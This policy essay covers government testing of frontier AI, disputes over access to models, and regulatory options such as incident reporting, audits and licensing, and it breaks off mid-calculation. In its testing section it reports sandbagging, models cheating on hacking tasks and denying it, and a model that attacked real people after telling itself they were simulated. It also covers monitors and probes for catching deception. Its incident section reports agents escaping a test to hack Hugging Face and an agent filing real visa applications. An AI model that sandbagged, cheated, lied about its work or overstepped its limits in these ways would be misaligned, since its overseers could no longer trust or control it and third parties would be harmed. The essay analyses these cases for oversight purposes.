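Developers' decisions are harder to trace to a test. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability under its own safety policy, and AISI said its test results supported that rating. OpenAI released the model in the same month. Companies have made their safeguards harder to break while working with AISI, but they had their own reasons to do so, and nobody has isolated the effect of the government's tests.

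AISI has started to turn its experience into more general guidance. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices for companies that could later become formal standards, but says that AISI is not trying to make them compulsory. So far, the tests have led to plenty of advice for developers but no binding rules.

### What a test can establish

A negative result is weak evidence partly for a simple mathematical reason. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

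(1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 1%. If testers run the model ten times, there is about a 90% chance that every run fails, in which case they will probably report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 a run, those attempts would cost about $50,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

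The formula covers only bad luck. It assumes that the testers gave the model the right tools and enough time, which they cannot check with a formula. The choice of task can also mislead them. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of its individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where one model solved every completed run and the other solved none. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. That finding and the Zero Energy result can both be right, because the targets were different and Zero Energy had no active defenders. Still, a minister who had read only the September report would have been poorly prepared for the results in December.

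A model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI calls it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. Models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that sandbagged unprompted, although in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search looked for written statements of intent, so it could not rule out sandbagging by models that left their intentions unwritten.

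Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise in simulations and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about being in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated could do the same in ordinary use.

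Cheating is also a problem for anyone who relies on scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested in July cheated on hacking tasks. Most would not admit it when asked. If a model gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend, the score no longer measures the skill they wanted to test. Somebody has to read what the model did, which is a lot of reading when a run uses tens of millions of tokens.

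Even sound test results go out of date. Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, then a later version with the same name solved it. Results from closed models also indicate what models that anyone can download will soon be able to do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government may have about half a year to prepare before others can use that ability without restriction.

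These problems lead testers back to fundamental questions. To interpret a failed test, they have to study how ability grows with the number of tokens and whether any method can catch a model that is holding back. AISI has done some of this research, comparing monitors that read a model's written output with probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complicated job, both became less accurate. If that pattern continues, tests of dangerous abilities will be least reliable for the models that matter most, and building more ranges will not make them more reliable.

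So a team that tests models still has to choose between basic and near-term work. Its members can spend the next five months on a successor to Zero Energy or on finding out whether models could hide their abilities from it.

### The disputes over access in 2026

All of this depends on access to the models, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) can get only by agreement with the companies. Some agreements are fairly broad, such as the partnership with Microsoft that AISI announced in May 2026, which covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Before June, its agreements with companies had given AISI early versions of many leading models, including Mythos Preview.

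US export controls first interrupted AISI's access to models in June 2026, for about three weeks. The controls were not aimed at the institute, and by July it was testing one of the restricted models, Mythos 5. But they showed that a company's government could block access even when the company was willing to share its model.

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to its newest model, Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left AISI out of tests before a release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also presented this as the company's decision. Anthropic's announcement said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that the company was working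 with the US government to widen access.

The government's part became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked for American officials to test new models first. "Because they're American companies," an official explained. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also gives the official's practical reason, to secure American systems before partners received the models. This reason has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, the country that has it first will want to repair its own. But giving a few British testers access is a much smaller risk than a public launch, and excluding them removes a second chance to notice something the Americans missed.

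By 12 October AISI was evaluating new models again, and Narayan announced that testing before release would continue. He credited the Dumfries House summit and close work with the US government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

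Zero Energy was ready when the model arrived, so the testers could run it many times at once, but in four days they could hardly have investigated a surprising result, designed a new task and tried again. If companies decide when AISI sees a model and for how long, AISI will tend to run quick, standard tests rather than do the slower work of finding out why a model behaves as it does.

When a dispute interrupts access, the evaluation of new models stops at once and ministers have to spend time and favours restoring access, but much fundamental research could carry on. Scientists can study sandbagging on open models, which they can retrain and take apart in ways that companies rarely allow with their own. Open models are now only months behind the companies' models. A taskforce that fears losing access again has a reason to do some research that doesn't depend on it.

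### Objections to spending so much on tests

Critics of AISI's emphasis can point to Zero Energy, a range that skilled people worked on for five months and two models solved the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete wrote. AISI now needs a harder range, and the next generation of models may solve that just as quickly. The people who worked on Zero Energy might otherwise have worked on questions whose answers last. Private testers such as Irregular can build ranges too, which makes the time spent harder to justify.

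Some of the effort spent on testing does contribute to research. AISI's search for sandbagging used records left over from ordinary tests, and its finding about safeguards needed results from many models. Staff who have broken a dozen safeguards probably have better ideas about why safeguards fail. But the records help research only if somebody has time to analyse them. When a new model arrives every few weeks and ministers want a result before each release, that analysis is the easiest work to put off.

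Others worry that testing makes companies look more responsible than they are. A customer who hears that a government institute examined a model may wrongly assume that the model passed. Testing can also help with marketing, as when AISI's findings on Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's claim that the model was extraordinarily powerful. But AISI's published results are hardly flattering, and include reports that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested and that models cheat.

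The objection is stronger when applied to what AISI leaves out. Its trends report does not name the models or companies behind its results, because AISI wanted to describe general trends rather than compare developers. Readers learn that simple, widely available jailbreaks work on some recent systems while others resist experts for hours, but they do not learn which systems these are. Companies with weak safeguards therefore escape embarrassment, and customers cannot avoid them. AISI might lose access if it named them, and after what happened in September, that is a reasonable fear. It could reduce the problem by giving a company a fixed period to repair a weakness before publishing the company's name, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

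Supporters of testing reply that no government can enforce a rule without people who can measure whether a company has kept it. This is convincing for rules about what models can do. If Parliament required developers to keep a model from helping with biological weapons, a government that had let its testers go would have to rely on the company's word that it had complied. It could not replace them quickly either, since the skill comes from practice on current models. The reply is weaker for other rules, because an official does not need to build a cyber range to see whether a company has reported an incident or published a safety plan.

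It also supports having a capable team more than it supports testing every model against every threat. A tax authority audits a small share of companies, and the possibility of an audit encourages many of the others to comply. AISI cannot do quite the same, because there are only a few frontier developers and a single bad release could do great harm. But it could contract out routine tests that private firms already do well, and keep its own staff for threats that involve secret information and for judging how much confidence a negative result justifies.

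## Near-term measures and what each needs to know

An official can check whether a company has published a safety plan without running any tests. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release is much harder, because nobody can yet say what passing a test proves. Most measures a taskforce could help bring about within two years fall between these two in difficulty, and several are already law in at least one jurisdiction.

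### The first laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies can already register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

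According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no particular standard for managing them.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines only four months ago, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

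| Law | In effect | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework. Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
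| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework. Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |

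### Incidents and near misses

An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell a government office about a serious failure by a deadline. Officials can then look for patterns and warn other companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for such a duty by pointing to aviation and medicine, where authorities already collect reports of failures and investigate them.

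Officials have to decide which failures companies must report, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, missed a serious one. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that loses control of its agents may therefore not have to report it, even if they break into another business.

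GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments extend incident reporting to near misses, events that could easily have caused serious harm but did not, and to failures during training, testing and internal use. One of Anthropic's test failures shows why. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, but an investigator would learn a good deal from the incident about what agents do when something prevents them from doing a task as planned.

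The missing knowledge here is mostly practical. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications only in October. Victims may also be unable to tell whose agent attacked them, so GovAI wants better ways to trace agents to their operators and rules on which records developers must keep. It also wants independent investigations of the worst cases. OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face, but European law does not require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

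### Whistleblowers and published frameworks

A whistleblower law stops a company from punishing staff who report a danger. It requires almost no knowledge of AI, and it can bring out facts that no test would reveal, such as a manager ignoring a warning. But it is difficult to draft. SB 53's main protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identifies. Ministers could probably close this gap faster than the others.

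A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it looks for, what it will do if it finds them, and who decides. The UK government asked companies for something similar before the Bletchley summit, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Twenty companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit of 2024 or afterwards, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published one.

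SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that companies may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security. A government needs no scientific knowledge to require publication, and a state lawyer with no training in AI can compare what a company promised with what it did. That comparison doesn't show whether the promised measures would work. The frameworks METR studied all rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and a company may not notice that its model has crossed one.

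### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises by reading records and interviewing staff, much as a financial auditor does. Judging whether the company's model is safe requires answers that alignment researchers don't have.

People who want compulsory audits often pass over how much an audit's usefulness depends on knowing how a model's behaviour in a test relates to its behaviour elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, whose buyers rely on independent crash tests rather than on the manufacturer's word. The comparison is good on independence, since AI companies currently test their own models or choose who does. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. But crash tests are useful because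 engineers know how a given force injures a human body, and nobody knows as much about how a model's test results relate to its behaviour outside the test.

California has gone ahead anyway with one law on organisations that verify AI systems and another that sets up a register of AI auditors, both of which Governor Newsom recently signed. An analysis of one auditor bill for the California State Assembly describes a commission that would write two sets of standards, a minimum one for whether a system complies with state law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The minimum standard looks achievable, but the advanced one would be harder to write because it would reflect "emerging best practices", and few of these exist for alignment.

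Even a modest audit involves trade-offs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that auditors who see more technical information do better work but create more ways for secrets to leak, and that in-house auditors pose less risk of leaks but are less independent. A taskforce with security clearances and its own testers could reduce these trade-offs, but only if it has the legal right to enter the companies.

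### Compute thresholds and technical standards

A compute threshold determines which companies a rule covers. It is easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. But the threshold works only if the relation between computation and danger is fairly stable, and if algorithms improve as fast as the earlier calculation suggested, that relation could change severalfold within a year. California has planned for this by having its Department of Technology review the evidence every year from 2027. The department can advise legislators to change which companies the law covers.

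SB 53 combines the compute threshold with a revenue test, which exempts small firms from the heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company with forty staff and no customers could train a very dangerous model. The law partly accounts for this by requiring smaller developers above the compute threshold to report critical incidents and publish a shorter transparency report.

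Technical standards are agreed methods, such as how to isolate a test environment or record what an agent did. AISI wrote in October that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because dangers now appear during development, before there is a product to release. A standard for isolation or record-keeping can draw on decades of computer security. A British standard could also build on the voluntary practices for handling incidents during training that the American standards institute and two security agencies published that month.

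A standard for alignment would depend on knowing how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes AISI's directors telling the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for doing this. A standards committee could still write an alignment standard, but it would be describing what companies do now.

### Licensing before release

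Under a licensing system, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can release a model. The regulator has to know how much risk is acceptable and how well its tests detect dangerous models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies submit 200 models and 10 are too dangerous to release. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones.

| | Fail the tests | Pass the tests | Total |
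|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe models | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Licensing cuts the share of released models that are dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. That may be well worth having, but licensing also holds up 19 safe models, and a government has to decide whether to accept that trade-off. The 80% figure is a deeper problem, because a regulator could estimate it only by knowing which models were really dangerous, and models that hide abilities during tests would make the estimate too high. The acceptable level of risk is a political decision that Britain has not made, and the Commons committee puts missing definitions of acceptable harm first on its list of gaps.

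Some proposals resemble licensing but have less ambitious requirements. A Californian ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), would require companies to submit a safety plan to a new seven-member commission and notify it before expanding what their systems can do. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout development, and powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown.

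The shutdown power needs the least science of these measures. Officials would use it on a model that was already doing harm, so they would need evidence of the harm and a company able to switch the model off. It would do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

### Checking an international agreement

Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to develop verification technology, which would have to let each country check the other's data centres without seeing its secrets. For example, an inspector might need to confirm that chips were being used to answer customers' questions and not to train a new model. This is a problem for hardware and security engineers, and solving it does not require anyone to understand alignment.

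In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide worked on AI verification and that total spending so far was below £15 million. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton discloses that he runs a Sheffield company that does this work, so his enthusiasm needs some discounting, but the figures are plausible for so new a field. He suggests that AISI start by reviewing existing pilot projects and giving feedback. A more ambitious step would be to try to fool them, for instance by disguising training as ordinary use. Britain did something similar around 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

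A taskforce could realistically expect tested prototypes within two years. A treaty that uses them would take much longer, and negotiators would still have to choose what to limit. To do that, they would need to know which inputs drive AI progress, and the answer is uncertain and changing.

| Measure | What officials need to know | How much of it exists | Dependence on unanswered fundamental questions |
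|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Who is likely to see a danger, and how employers retaliate | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Which events to count, and how to notice and trace them | Most, though tracing agents is difficult | Low |
| Published safety frameworks | What a company should disclose | Most | Low for publication, high for judging whether a plan would work |
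| International verification | How to check a data centre without exposing its secrets | Little, but the gaps are mainly in engineering | Low for the equipment, moderate for choosing what to limit |
| Compute thresholds | How much computation a dangerous ability needs | Some, and it goes out of date quickly | Moderate |
| Independent audits | Whether a company kept its promises, and whether its model is safe | Methods exist for the promises but not for safety | Moderate |
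| Technical standards | Which practices work | A lot for security and records, little for alignment | Moderate to high |
| Licensing before release | How much risk is acceptable, and how often tests miss a dangerous model | Very little | High |

### What Britain has proposed

On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures mostly from the upper half of this table. The Cabinet Office said ministers would consider, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to support AI verification, with details to follow, and to extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped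 find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities in government systems.

The bill already requires organisations that run essential services to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. That duty falls on the victims of attacks and their suppliers, and it would not by itself make a developer report that an agent had escaped from a test. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan about this in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In mid-November the business committee found that there was still no mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

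On 30 November Burnham proposed four international "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes them as follows:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
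3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. It can already be specific about the second guardrail, because other governments have drafted reporting rules and found their faults. It can also say a fair amount about the third. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), which would help with the access problem.

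The first guardrail is the most important but, given the directors' warning about alignment, also the one AISI is least able to turn into a standard. A useful standard could still cover its second half, with rules for monitoring agents and cutting off their access. If the Compact included the first half as well, governments would be promising something no company can deliver.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) says the Manchester summit is next November, which leaves less than a year to persuade them.

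### The argument for putting policy first

Many campaigners think governments know enough to legislate now and that a taskforce should put most of its effort into helping them. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems are already causing harm, or coming close to it.
2. Chances to legislate are rare and soon pass.
3. Duties to disclose produce the evidence that research needs.
4. Companies do not keep voluntary promises when competition makes them costly.

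On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations proposed a version of this in a letter to the US Senate. The letter has unusually broad backing, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers, the organisations asked for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. They did not specify what the standards should require. Audits of a company's conduct could begin soon, but gaps in alignment research would make it hard to set binding standards for how safe a model must be.

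The evidence for present harm has become much stronger. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished. But legislators cannot tell from evidence of harm alone which rule would prevent it, and rules written early can target the wrong harms. California, for example, based its definition on deaths and injuries, but the first big failure was a hack that injured nobody.

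This example supports early legislation better than it first appears. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, within weeks of the hack. Widening a definition in an existing law is easier than setting up a reporting office from nothing. Early mistakes also do less harm in some laws than in others. If a reporting duty is too broad, officials receive some reports they don't need, whereas a ban that is too broad can stop valuable work for years.

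California's record also casts doubt on the idea that chances to legislate are rare. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, and after the incidents of 2026 he made recommendations that include a shutdown power. The delay may still have mattered. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack.

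Rushed legislation also does harm, much of it to small firms. A law that takes two full-time staff to comply with would occupy a fifth of a ten-person company's workforce, but a negligible share of a 5,000-person company's. When a market leader asks for stricter rules, legislators should consider whether its rivals could afford them. Revenue thresholds mostly solve this problem in the present laws. They would work less well under a licensing system, because exempting small developers could exempt some of the models that most need checking.

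*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that disclosure helps research. It describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a partial way out, because the law requires companies to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later.

In practice, little of the evidence reaches researchers. Californians cannot obtain incident reports under the state's public records law and, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but yearly totals won't help researchers study why agents escape. A taskforce could solve this if the law let its scientists read the full reports in private. Without that access, the premise is much weaker than its supporters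 assume.

There is good evidence that competition strains voluntary promises. Milton quotes Dario Amodei saying that he would like five to ten years to develop powerful AI but that rivals abroad make slowing down impossible. This counts against relying on promises, and also against relying on one country's laws, since a British or American statute would not bind those rivals. It supports an international agreement more than it supports most of the measures in the Senate letter.

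Binding rules can also give false assurance. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He has since moved towards stricter rules, but his argument is still a good one. A framework that meets every legal requirement may contain measures that don't work, and a customer who knows the law regulates a company is unlikely to read its framework.

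Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more thorough case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base strong rules on it. They also argue that licences and similar limits on who may have powerful AI become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one flaw can affect everybody. They would rather make society resilient, with defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, and have governments collect better evidence.

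They expected AI to change society over decades, leaving plenty of time for this. The pace of change in 2026 makes that harder to believe, and better software security would not stop a developer from losing control of its own agents. But their practical advice is still sound. Britain's pilots for finding vulnerabilities build resilience in their sense, and reporting duties help collect evidence. Their objections apply mainly to licensing and to bans above a compute threshold, so even an opponent of early restrictions could accept whistleblower protection and near-miss reporting. A taskforce could help ministers draft both without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

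## Acting before the science is settled

Whether a government should act early depends partly on how easily it could reverse a mistake, and partly on whether research will bring an answer in time to inform the decision. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, near-miss reporting will have done little damage, but a licensing system or a ban could have done a great deal. Ministers may have to decide on licensing or a ban long before alignment researchers can tell them whether the country needs it.

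### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. The effects become clear only once many people use it, and by then so much has been built around it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city may decide that it has too many cars only after it has built suburbs that people cannot reach on foot.

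*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma", which also counts the harm that early rules can do. AI changes faster than anyone can collect evidence about its effects, so governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early, or leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The dilemma is sharpest for dangers that depend on future abilities, where the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It is milder for AI-generated media, where researchers can study real cases. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and AISI provides part of its secretariat.

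In July 2026, scientists from every UN region similarly warned in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* that governments may miss their chance to act if they hold off until the evidence is conclusive. A minister can accept this and still not know what to do. To decide, someone has to estimate how useful an answer would be and what could be lost by waiting for it.

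### Irreversible choices

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact first. It is zero if they would make the same choice whatever they learned, and it can be large when the decision is finely balanced and hard to undo.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic analysis of irreversible choices. In an invented example, a government can clear a forest for farming now and earn 120 in total, or clear it in ten years and earn 100. If left standing, the forest will prove to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability, and surveys will show which in ten years. Preserving it for ever is worth 110 on average, so a government that had to make a permanent decision now would clear it. But if it waits, it can keep the forest if the value is 200 and clear it for 100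 if the value is 20, which averages 150. That is 30 more than it would earn by clearing now, a gain economists call the quasi-option value (OECD, *Quasi-option value*).

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the result rests on a simple inequality. If P is the later value of keeping the forest and C the later value of clearing it, then

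E[max(P, C)] ≥ max(E[P], E[C]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Choosing after learning can't be worse on average than choosing before, apart from whatever the delay itself costs. Nobody needs to be unusually afraid of risk for this to hold.

The OECD points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if the missing knowledge cannot be obtained. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is often false for AI. Much of what people know about agents escaping from tests comes from companies that ran the agents and disclosed what happened. A government that waits may therefore learn less than one that requires companies to report such incidents.

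Releasing an AI model and restricting AI can both be hard to undo. The forest argument supports restriction because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A strict licensing law, however, might drive a laboratory abroad, and repealing the law would not bring its staff back. Firms that make money from compliance would also lobby to keep it. Economists met the same difficulty with climate change, where the OECD identifies two irreversibilities, the unrecoverable cost of action and the warming itself. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* calls these the "sunk costs" of a regulation and the "sunk benefits" of avoided environmental degradation. With irreversibility on both sides, Arrow and Fisher's result favours whichever choice a government could more easily take back, whether that is acting or waiting.

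### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

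Society learns by watching. If μ is the estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the rate at which one would arrive if it is coming, then each year without a disaster lowers μ according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In one numerical example, the probability that the new technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on these two figures, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and in the example the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

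Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. With a higher growth rate, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Damage grows with capability, and because most of the benefit lies far in the future, a few years of delay sacrifice relatively little of it. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefit.

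Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. The remedy in the model is a tax set separately for each sector or, if that is impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Society is neutral about risk, so a small chance of an enormous loss counts the same as a certain loss with the same average.
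- People learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology.
- Adoption is partly irreversible.
- Regulators cannot make a use safer, only delay it.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that relaxing their model's assumptions could change the results. If early use taught people how to use AI safely, experiments in a few sectors would be worthwhile, and if rules could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. Their 40-year schedule is an illustration, and nobody could follow it now, since Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people already used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. The model also concerns the spread of AI through the economy, whereas the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing and development, so keeping AI out of schools would not have prevented them.

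By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. A government can then respond to harm that has happened instead of guessing what might happen. Liability is attractive for ordinary harms, but a company can pay no more than it owns, and a victim first has to find out whose AI agent did the damage. Liability is therefore least useful for the catastrophes that make people want early rules.

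### A worked example

A much simpler model shows how research and rules depend on each other. Suppose a danger from AI is real with probability 0.2. If it is real, it does harm costing 100 over a period of perhaps ten years. A rule costs 15 over the same period and prevents 80% of the harm. These numbers are invented.

| What the government does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never regulates | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
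| Keeps a rule for the whole period | 15 + 0.2 × 20 | 19 |
| Knows the truth at the start, and regulates only if the danger is real | 0.2 × (15 + 20) | 7 |

Without research, the best the government can do is 19. Perfect knowledge at the start would reduce this to 7, a gain of 12, whereas making the better choice between regulating and not regulating on present knowledge gains only 1. People could therefore argue for years about whether to have the rule and gain very little from getting the answer right.

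Research takes time, though. Let d be the fraction of the period that passes before it answers, and suppose that costs and harm are spread evenly. A government that waits without a rule pays at the rate of 20 until the answer arrives and at the rate of 7 afterwards:

20d + 7(1 − d) = 7 + 13d

A government that starts with a rule, and drops it if the danger proves unreal, pays at the rate of 19 until the answer arrives:

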